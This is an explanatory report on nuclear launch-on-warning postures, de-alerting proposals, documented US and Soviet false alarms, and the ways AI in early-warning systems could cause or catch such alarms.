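# De-alerting and ending launch on warning as protection against AI-driven nuclear false alarms

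## What are launch on warning and de-alerting?

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an incoming attack and before any warhead has exploded. The alternative is riding out the attack, which means waiting for confirmed nuclear explosions before deciding whether to retaliate. De-alerting means changing a weapon, or the procedures around it, so that it takes longer to launch, anywhere from minutes to days.

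The United States and Russia both have war plans that include launch on warning and keep missiles ready to carry them out. Officials have argued over the practice since the late 1950s, chiefly because sensors and computers make mistakes. A false alarm is a false report of an attack or of preparations for one. A president who believed a false alarm and launched missiles would start a nuclear war. The argument now extends to AI, which armed forces are considering for the systems that collect and interpret warnings.

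Most public evidence is about the United States. Soviet nuclear strategy is largely undocumented, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental group that publishes declassified US records.

### From detection to launch

Suppose Russia fires a large number of land-based missiles at the silos that hold the American ones. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to arrive. A missile from a submarine already close to the United States can arrive in 15, by the figures of Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. (Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer in the 1970s and became the most persistent critic of launch on warning.)

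Infrared satellites detect the launch first, from the heat of the burning rocket motors. They would do so within three minutes, according to *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), a report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missiles in flight (Cortino and Murphy, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, 2026). Radar picks up an ICBM several minutes after the satellites do, according to Hart and Goldwater's Senate report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). The hardware it describes is out of date, but the sequence is still the same.

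The military calls this double check dual phenomenology, meaning that two kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, should both detect an attack. Other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground can resemble a missile to a heat sensor, but radar doesn't have this weakness because it tracks solid objects. Neither sensor can show whether an incoming missile's warhead is armed, as Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology point out in *Launch Under Attack*, published by War on the Rocks.

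Crews at the warning centres have about three minutes from the first sensor reports to give a preliminary judgement. Officers then confer over linked lines, with more senior people joining at each stage. Hart and Goldwater described three conferences. In the first, duty officers at four command posts compared their data. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff joined the second. The third, which had never been held as of October 1980, would bring in the president.

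The head of Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the options in a minute at most, and in as little as 30 seconds in some high-threat situations. The president can order a launch without anyone's consent. Once he or she chooses an option and gives an identifying code, the Pentagon's war room takes a couple of minutes to prepare and send the order, which is shorter than a tweet and includes the codes that unlock the weapons. The underground crews finish their checklist in a little over a minute. According to Blair, as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos less than five minutes after the president gives the order. Nobody can recall the missiles, and they have no self-destruct mechanism.

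Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that carry warnings up the chain of command and launch orders down it.

The president's decision time is the minutes between hearing of an attack and the last moment at which a launch order would still take effect. A rough estimate requires the figures above and one more. According to a 1975 study by the research group RAND, in the National Security Archive's collection, Minuteman missiles, the American ICBMs, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

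| Minutes | Land-based missile | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Detection by satellite | −3 | −3 |
| Assessment at the warning centres | −4 | −4 |
| Briefing the president | −1 | −1 |
| Order, checklist, and climb to high altitude | −7 | −7 |
| Left for the decision | 15 | 0 |

Even the 15-minute figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the president picks up at once, that the advisers are already on the line, and that nobody waits for a late radar report. Blair writes that in exercises and real incidents, word often failed to reach key advisers in time. In two past false alarms, staff at the warning centres reportedly lost their posts because they took eight minutes to make their assessment.

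Most published estimates are therefore lower. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives the president at most 12 minutes and probably much less. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, give the same maximum, but both sources take it from the disarmament group Global Zero, so they count as one estimate. Blair estimates six minutes or less in some high-threat situations. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. Montoya and Kemp give a range of zero to 20 minutes, with zero for missiles launched from submarines near the coast. All these figures come from outside government, mostly from people who want the posture changed. But Robert McNamara used a similar figure as defence secretary in 1961, when he told a senator that 15 minutes of warning would be enough to assess the attack, hold the conference, send the order and launch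 most of the missiles then on alert.

Strategic Command can give the president more time by starting the process earlier. Blair reports that it now tries to start before anyone has confirmed an attack, sometimes before a missile has left the ground. The evidence of an attack is weaker at that point.

### Why the posture exists

Missile silos are fixed targets, and an attack would destroy many of the missiles still inside them. A president who believes a warning of attack may therefore feel that the choice is to launch the missiles or lose them, which analysts call the use-or-lose problem. The memory of 1941, when surprise attacks brought both the Soviet Union and the United States into the Second World War, contributed to this fear.

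Early-warning radars in the early 1960s gave the US about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack, and satellites followed in the early 1970s. By the end of that decade, the US war plan included the option to launch on warning. Harold Brown, who supported including it as defence secretary, had argued in 1970 that the mere possibility of such a launch would make a Soviet attack on US missile silos "relatively risky and unattractive". Military planners also wanted to hit urgent targets, such as missile bases and command centres, as fast as possible.

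Some government officials opposed launch on warning from the start. According to a witness, McNamara told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary, even if avoiding it required 10,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1979 William Odom, a colonel on the White House staff, wrote that the warning systems were not good enough to rely on for this and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos anyway, but his superiors kept the option.

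Submarines at sea do not face this pressure, because an attacker cannot find and destroy them. They are the core of a second-strike force, the weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. Mobile missiles are the other main part. American submarines on patrol are also on alert and can fire about 15 minutes after an order, but they can wait for months if necessary.

Strategic Command denied in 2007 that the president faces a use-or-lose problem, arguing that the submarines could answer any attack. In their War on the Rocks article, Montoya and Kemp simulated Russian attacks on all 400 American missile silos, ranging from one warhead per silo to every ballistic missile Russia deploys, with 10,000 runs for each case. They assumed that no Russian missile would fail and that no explosion would disturb another incoming warhead. About 205 American missiles survived the lightest attack and about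 102 survived the heaviest.

They then compared the number of missiles with the number of targets. About 300 of the 400 US missiles would be aimed at Russia's missile, bomber and submarine bases, which leaves 100 for everything else. After an all-out Russian attack, Russia's missile bases would be empty, and about 102 US missiles would remain for the other targets. By this reckoning, the United States loses almost nothing by waiting.

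The match holds only for an all-out attack. After a lighter attack, Russia would still have missiles in its silos, and 205 American missiles would probably not cover the whole list without help from the submarines. The simulations also count missiles but leave out the command system. Blair considers that system as much a source of the pressure as the silos, because a surviving missile is useless if nobody is left to order its launch or the order cannot get through. He proposes protecting the command system, giving up the silo missiles and relying on the submarines.

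The pressure also depends on what the warning shows. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that it arises only with a massive attack on the nuclear forces. A president should therefore feel less pressure from a false alarm of one missile than from a false alarm of hundreds.

### Readiness, plans, policy and hardware

People debating this subject tend to confuse four things. Readiness means that crews are on duty and missiles can launch within minutes of an order. A plan to launch on warning is an option in the war plan, which the forces rehearse. A policy of relying on that option reflects a judgement that deterrence would fail without it. De-alerting changes the hardware or the launch procedures so that a prompt launch is no longer possible.

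The United States has plans to launch nuclear weapons during an attack and keeps forces ready to do so, but its official position is that it does not depend on this option. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said that the country keeps this ability but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response". President Reagan had signed a similar directive, which added that Soviet planners should remain uncertain about what the United States would do. Defenders of the posture quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations point out that nothing requires a president to launch.

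Critics reply that the exercises matter more than the declarations. General Lee Butler, who commanded the US strategic forces in the early 1990s, said that planners had built a system that drove the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair wrote in 2018 that exercises still put this kind of pressure on the president, despite President Obama's instruction to reduce reliance on launch on warning.

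The official term, "launch under attack", is also confusing. During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave it the same definition as "launch on warning", which was a launch after an attack is detected but before the first warhead arrives. Some writers use it only for launches made after more than one kind of sensor has confirmed the attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers the official term misleading because nobody can be sure of a nuclear attack until something has exploded.

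A president could renounce launch on warning by order and leave every missile as ready as before. Under a similar proposal by Brown and Lewis, the president would tell the military to plan and train for retaliation over days or longer, and some forces would stay on alert to buy that time. Such an order changes no hardware, so a later president, or the same one in a crisis, could reverse it quickly. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants both to remove the option from the war plans and to take silo missiles off alert.

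American bombers are an example of de-alerting. Until 1991, they stood armed and ready to take off within 15 minutes. President George H. W. Bush then ordered the crews to stand down and store the weapons separately, after which getting an armed bomber into the air took up to 24 hours. Re-alerting means returning a weapon to readiness for prompt launch, and Strategic Command can still do this with the bombers in a crisis. Proposals for de-alerting missiles range from opening a safety switch in the silo to storing the warheads elsewhere.

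### The quarrel over "hair-trigger alert"

Critics often say that missiles kept ready to launch are on "hair-trigger alert." The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What is Hair-Trigger Alert?* (2014) applies the phrase to missiles that round-the-clock crews can launch in as few as ten minutes. Blair (2007) recalled that George W. Bush also used the phrase as a presidential candidate in 2000, when he called for taking as many weapons as possible off that status.

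Strategic Command rejects the phrase and prefers "day-to-day alert". In answers printed in the Arms Control Association's *Text of Nov. 28 E-mail from Strategic Command responding to ACT's questions* (2007), it objected that the phrase ignores the safeguards and deliberate steps involved in launching a missile. James Miller, a Pentagon official, told Congress much the same in 2011, in testimony quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. He said parts of the force can fire rapidly once the president authorises it, but safeguards prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch.

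Both descriptions can be accurate, because they concern different failures. An accidental launch happens when a system goes wrong, and an unauthorised launch happens when somebody fires without an order from the president. Codes, locks and the rule that no one may act alone guard against both. They would not stop a mistaken launch, which the president properly orders in response to a false warning. The safeguards against that are the double check by satellite and radar and the series of escalating conferences, which have to finish within the same few minutes as everything else.

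Even people who share Blair's worry have doubts about the term "hair-trigger". Arms Control Wonk (2007) quoted his argument that the launch machinery has a "hair-trigger quality" but questioned whether the phrase helped. Brown and Lewis say it expresses a subjective judgement that the risk of a mistaken launch outweighs the benefit of keeping forces ready.

### Where AI comes in

The warning system produced errors long before anyone thought of adding AI to it. According to an internal Strategic Command instruction from 2011, operators can adjust the rate of false reports but can never bring it to zero (Hayes 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*).

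Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI to enter this system mainly in warning and in decision support, meaning software that sorts, summarises or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who decides. They think AI could reduce false positives by combining data from many sensors. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, is more worried about the people who read the output. He warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in what they are told, and that time pressure and stress worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

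If AI makes warnings less reliable, whether a slower posture would make the errors harmless depends largely on the kind of warning. A tactical warning is a report that missiles are in flight. If it is false, a president who waits will learn so within about half an hour, when no missiles land. A strategic warning is a report that an enemy is preparing to attack. There is no set time by which a false one will be exposed, and a leader who believes it may ready more weapons or even strike first, whether or not the country has given up launch on warning.

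## What stopped past false alarms from causing a launch?

No false alarm has ever led to a nuclear launch. In the best-documented American cases, officers noticed within minutes that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. The Soviet cases are harder to judge. An officer rejected the most famous alarm, but Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded before retaliating, so a mistake by him might have changed little.

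### How often alarms occurred

Hart and Goldwater give the fullest public count of US warning officers' conferences, with totals for each level from January 1979 to June 1980.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment, with senior officers | 2 | 2 |
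| Missile attack, with the president | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences, almost seven a day, dealt with heat sources the satellites picked up and with changes to the sensors. Conferences about possible threats took place roughly twice a week. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that ran the warning centre in Colorado, estimated that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. Nobody had kept records of those faults before June 1980.

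GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. But a White House memo from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference, so there were probably only four such conferences.

Two of the four false alarms did not involve computer faults. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. William Odom took the call at the White House at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he told his superior, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five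 minutes".

In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of their training, and one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the threat assessment conference ended five minutes later, once it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

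### The exercise data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning screens. NORAD was testing software on the same computer system that handled real warnings. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) rejects press reports that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

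The screens showed a full-scale attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. The warning did not look like a local fault, because it appeared at NORAD, the Pentagon, the Pentagon's alternate command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles (Union of Concerned Scientists, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*).

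Doubts about the NORAD alarm of 9 November 1979 arose within a minute, according to a report by Harold Brown, the defence secretary, that accompanied Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computers. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars showed no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 approaching. Officers on the conference call judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, by which time a missile from a nearby submarine would have been more than halfway through its 15-minute flight.

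Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Accounts conflict on whether the nuclear forces also went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes of a "full alert". But Brown told President Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear force had raised its alert level. Brown's report is the closest of these accounts to the events, but he also wrote it to reassure.

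### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so they showed no attack, and the staff could not see the messages they were sending.

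The main alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, and Hart and Goldwater's report together give the sequence:

- SAC's screen showed two missiles from submarines, then 200.
- In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their planes to start the engines.
- Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the radars that watch for ICBMs.
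- The Pentagon's screen stayed clear for 12 minutes and then showed 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards it showed 220 ICBMs, all of which had supposedly already landed.

In a later memo, *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the command centres had recognised the data as false within two or three minutes. According to Hart and Goldwater's interviews, officers rejected the data because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things.

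Ending the alarm took much longer than recognizing that it was false. The threat assessment conference closed 32 minutes after the first false display. Before it closed, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat. This happened because preparing the command post for take-off was a standard step once such a conference began.

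A well-known story probably belongs to that night. Robert Gates, who worked on the White House staff and later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had seen no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The three o'clock call fits the June alarm, and Odom later wrote that he had listened in on the June conference. If Gates's second-hand account is right, the warning officers' doubts were slow to reach the White House.

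Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and it recurred. Software installed to catch it did not work, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Until then, SAC had required its duty officer to alert the crews on any indication of attack. *3/6 June False Indications*, a military talking paper, sets out a new rule under which SAC would wait until either NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning or the sensors reported an attack directly.

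Official accounts differ on how dangerous these alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war. GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and its head told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985) that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Hart and Goldwater have better evidence for their narrower claim, since they reconstructed the events step by step and found that the response went no further than bombers running their engines. GAO's worry about a crisis is harder to dismiss, because the Soviet Union might have noticed the bombers. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already protested to Carter about the November alarm, calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger".

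### Petrov and the satellites, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very tense. The satellite system had formally entered service only nine months earlier, and its software misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as a missile's flame.

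*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, gives the fullest recent account of the Petrov false alarm. The computer reported one launch and, a few minutes later, several more, which raised the alarm to "missile attack". The warning went up the chain of command automatically and apparently reached the General Staff. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and programs and found nothing wrong, but the operators could see no missile in the picture from the satellite's sensor. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. Podvig does not say how long the episode lasted, though it must have been at least several minutes.

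Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. The computer had reported five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to involve far more. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year, and he distrusted the new satellites. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* notes that ground radar showed nothing. Radar would have picked up real missiles only minutes after the satellites did, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence of a false alarm at first and became stronger as time passed.

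Petrov thought luck had played a part in preventing a nuclear war, though the usual account credits his judgement. Thirty years after the false alarm, he told the BBC that any of his fellow officers would have reported a real attack, according to a press report by Sweeney.

Podvig admires Petrov's decision but thinks a launch was extremely unlikely whatever Petrov had reported. As Podvig explained in a post for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would also have assessed the alarm. If all three had believed it, the political and military leaders could have issued what Podvig calls a preliminary command. In peacetime, the Soviet command system was physically unable to carry out a launch order until it received this command. The General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet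 territory before anyone ordered a launch.

The Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. It had no radars close to the United States, so its leaders would have had too little time to decide. They also expected enough missiles to survive an attack for it to retaliate. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of the mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

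Bruce Blair took the opposite view. He said, in a remark quoted in the encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov*, that Soviet leaders who were told of an attack and had a couple of minutes to decide "would make a decision to retaliate". *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022), from the think tank Chatham House, is closer to Podvig's view and says that the alarm could have led to a preliminary command.

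Podvig has the stronger case, because he describes a procedure and the reasons for it, while Blair was predicting how frightened people would behave. But most of what is known about the procedure comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and Podvig himself says it was technically possible to launch on warning alone. The preliminary command would also have been a real step towards war, because it allowed a reserve command post to order a launch if that post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership.

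### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance. Podvig thinks the most likely explanation for the alarm is that the notice never reached the Russian radar operators. The radar worked properly and detected a real rocket, which was much larger than any previously launched from the site.

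On radar, the rocket looked like a Trident, the American submarine missile. Forden, Podvig and Postol compared the two flights in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). The rocket's last stage moved at about the speed and height of a Trident in mid-boost, with a burnt-out stage trailing it at the right distance, and it shed its nose cone at a similar altitude. Although the rocket was flying away from Russia, it crossed the route that American ICBMs would take to Moscow, so it could have been an opening shot meant to blind the Russian radars with nuclear explosions high above them.

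Russian officers reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near the top of its flight. Forden and colleagues infer that data from Russian satellites ended the alarm, because the satellites were monitoring the American missile fields and detected no launches. Trying to blind the radars would have made sense only if an attack was to follow. The satellites could not detect missiles launched from submarines in the Atlantic or Pacific, so the reassurance was incomplete.

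President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russian leaders use this terminal to confer and to authorise the preliminary command. The standard account, repeated in a history by EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, adds that Russian nuclear forces went on alert. The article *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026) quotes a former CIA official who called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". It also reports that many Russians took Yeltsin's announcement for bravado, meant to distract from the war in Chechnya.

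Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the briefcase during the alarm. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that aides demonstrated the device to him the next day. Even if he did use it, he could at most have helped issue the preliminary command, and there is no account of him doing so. In 2000 Podvig and his co-authors listed the incident among false alarms that nearly triggered nuclear war, but his later work makes it look much less dangerous.

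### What did the work

In both American cases, the sensors worked correctly, and the false warnings came from the equipment between them and the screens. Having two kinds of sensor helped only because some of their data reached the officers by a separate route. If SAC and the Pentagon had seen only NORAD's processed output, the screens would have shown an attack even with both kinds of sensor working perfectly. A single AI program that combined the satellite and radar data for everyone would create the same weakness.

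Differences between the command posts also helped in June 1980, since a real attack would not have shown up as 200 missiles at one post and none at another. Five years later, Bowsher listed as a defect that NORAD's computers and those at the other posts processed data differently and could reach different assessments. Removing such differences makes real warnings clearer but could also remove a clue that a warning is false.

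Political context mattered most in 1983 and 1995. In 1983, Petrov could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and in 1995 an attack with a single Trident was just as puzzling. Podvig adds that Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, which made it easier to dismiss an alarm that followed neither. This check is weakest in a crisis, when an attack is plausible. It would also have helped less in November 1979, when the exercise data resembled the attack that American officers had trained to expect.

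Distrust of the equipment helped Petrov, and it was common in Soviet forces. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. But distrust can also lead people to ignore a real alarm, and Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not have that effect. Distrust also fades as equipment improves, so people may believe a rare error from a system with a long record of accuracy.

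A slower launch posture would help most when officers have to wait for evidence about an alarm, and would add little when they can disprove it at once. In June 1980 the officers needed only two or three minutes because they already had the evidence against the alarm. In March 1980 and January 1995 the missile or rocket was real, and nobody could be sure where it was going until it had flown further. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran a simulated Chinese attack for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The alarm reached the General Staff, and the army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

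Podvig thinks the Soviet Union's most important protection was perhaps its decision not to rely on launch on warning. The United States, whose war plan included that option, relied on officers to reject false alarms before they reached the president.

### What a record without a mistaken launch can show

Officials and critics have drawn opposite conclusions from the false alarms. Brown told Carter that the November 1979 alarm gave "considerable reassurance" because people had caught the computer error. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, saw the alarms as signs of deeper flaws in the command system. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officers might have gone further if Soviet missile tests had coincided with an alarm or if relations with Moscow had been worse. He also thought that officials who blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape were avoiding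 the larger problem.

The record supports Brown in that people repeatedly rejected false warnings in peacetime, including warnings of a massive attack. It supports Sagan in that each repair dealt with the last fault and the next alarm had a different cause. After November 1979, Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a repeat, and NORAD later built a separate $16 million test centre. The chip failed within seven months of that assurance, and in 1985 Bowsher reported that false alarms were still occurring. Moonrise had triggered a false alarm from a radar in Greenland in 1960, and sunlight on clouds triggered one from Soviet satellites in 1983. Past causes are a poor guide to the next one because many close calls have been unexpected and peculiar, as Scouras stresses in his work for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

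Using these alarms to estimate the risk of a mistaken launch is much harder. Suppose each serious alarm had the same chance of ending in a launch, regardless of the others. Even if that chance were 53 per cent, four alarms in a row would pass without a launch about one time in 20. The four American threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 are therefore weak evidence that the chance was low.

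Using all 147 conferences about possible threats lowers the figure to 2 per cent. At two conferences a week, that would still mean about two mistaken launches a year. Decades have passed without one, so the true figure must be far lower. But officers dismissed most of these alarms easily, so the record is weak evidence of how they would handle harder cases. Any such count is also biased, because an all-out nuclear war might leave nobody to make it.

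Some situations hardly appear in the record. No American alarm from 1979 or 1980 reached the stage where the president joins the conference, so those cases cannot show how a president would respond to a convincing false warning. None of the four main alarms happened during a direct military confrontation between the two countries, although 1983 was a tense year. None involved satellites and radar both reporting the same nonexistent attack.

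The outcomes also cannot show whether the American or the Soviet posture was safer, since neither country launched by mistake. The argument for the Soviet posture is that a leader who was waiting for explosions could be tricked only by a false report of them. That protection may now be weaker, because Russia's published doctrine has since 2020 listed reliable data on a ballistic missile attack among the conditions that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. Podvig suspects that the underlying procedures have stayed much the same, but he writes that a real move to launch on warning would definitely make false alarms more dangerous.

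## How could AI tools cause or prevent a false alarm?

An AI tool could cause a false alarm by misreading sensor data, or by making a person's misreading look well supported. It could also prevent one by catching a fault that hurried officers would miss. Most such tools for nuclear warning are still in development or only proposed, so much of the evidence comes from other military uses of AI.

"AI" here covers very different kinds of software. Rule-based systems follow if-then rules written by people and always give the same output for the same input. Machine-learning systems find patterns in examples, and their answers are probabilities. Chatbots are machine-learning systems that generate text, and they can present false content as certain. Missile-warning systems use rule-based AI to identify a launch and work out its path, then pass the result to human operators to check, according to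 Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. Security planners have preferred such software because they can predict and verify what it will do.

### Where AI enters the warning process

| Stage | What AI would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning sensor data | Filter out noise and spot failing sensors | Rule-based processing in service; machine learning proposed |
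| Classifying objects | Tell missiles from other objects | Machine-learning software in development in 2024 |
| Fusing sources | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence data | One system in use at NORAD; a more ambitious one sought in 2026 |
| Writing the assessment | Summarise evidence and draft reports | In use in ordinary military intelligence; unclear in nuclear warning |
| Presenting it to leaders | Display the situation and the options | Planned by US Strategic Command |

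American early-warning radars are already semi-automatic, according to Hruby and Miller's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They track many objects at once, tell types of vehicle apart, and calculate where each object came from and where it will land. Trained staff set the priorities and make the final check. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* also reports that the warning sensors use simpler forms of AI.

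Russia also automates a later step. When its system records a launch, it automatically sends a warning to the leadership. The officer on duty reports through a separate channel and can argue that the warning is a mistake. A classification error could therefore begin moving up the chain of command before anyone had assessed it.

In 2024, Northrop Grumman, a US defence contractor, was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, but whether it will succeed is an open question. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 had about the speed and altitude of a Trident missile, so software that relied on those features might also have mistaken it for one, as Russian radar operators did.

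Other classification tasks are harder. Hypersonic missiles manoeuvre in flight, and ground radars detect them late. Hruby and Miller suggest that AI could compare an observed flight with known missile types and predict the target. The prediction would become more accurate later in the flight, when less time remained to act on it. They also mention that AI might distinguish nuclear from conventional warheads in flight. This seems doubtful because satellites and radars observe heat, shape and motion, which can be the same whether a given missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

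NORAD already uses an AI system called Pathfinder to combine feeds from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that were previously in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner report that operators can now assess threats faster. How much Pathfinder contributes to judging a missile attack is not public.

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had worked with NORAD on Pathfinder, asked companies for something more ambitious. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is a solicitation, so it describes what the Pentagon wants and not what it has. The main requirements are:

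- The software would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, map data and classified intelligence reports.
- It would display a result within five seconds of the data arriving, and ideally within two.
- Its alerts would carry confidence scores, and its outputs would show their reasoning and where the data came from.
- It would send results both to people's screens and directly to other machines.

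The alerts would support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". A person in the loop makes each decision, while a person on the loop supervises the machine and can step in.

The solicitation does not mention nuclear warning. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, connects it with missile defence, where crews must decide quickly when and where to use scarce interceptors. A few seconds matter much more to those crews than to a warning officer who has about three minutes to reach a judgement. But a combined picture of missile threats would be an obvious input for nuclear warning, and direct links between machines would let an error spread before anyone looked at it.

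Some commanders have wanted people to be less directly involved in missile detection. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that humans should be on the loop instead of in it, to take advantage of the machines' speed.

AI could also start the warning process earlier. Hruby and Miller describe a case in which satellites see preparations at a launch site and then detect a launch there. Software could begin to assess the apparent attack, or send the alert, before radar confirmed it. Leaders would gain time, but they would spend it considering an alarm that radar might then show to be false.

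There is little public evidence about the writing stage. Mishra and Reiner write that language tools "could be and often are applied" to diplomatic messages and intelligence reports to look for signs of rising tension, but they name no system that does this for nuclear warning. Fortune (2024) reported that one company, Rhombus Power, says it alerts governments to imminent North Korean missile launches and that it predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 per cent certainty. This record is weak evidence of reliability without a count of the launches and invasions the company predicted that never happened.

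US Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". It also promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. In the same statement, it described opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in nuclear systems, which suggests adoption was at an early stage. Russia has announced it will add AI to the Moscow centre that assesses global threats, and China has shown interest in similar tools for its commanders.

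### Why the software could be wrong

No country has detected a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers can't train a machine-learning system on data from one. Test launches provide some real data on what a missile looks like. For newer missiles with few tests, engineers have to add synthetic data generated from physical models of how a rocket burns and flies. The Defense Innovation Unit lists the ability to generate or use synthetic data as an advantage for bidders. Hruby and Miller point out that examples of early-warning failures are scarce too, so engineers would have to simulate them.

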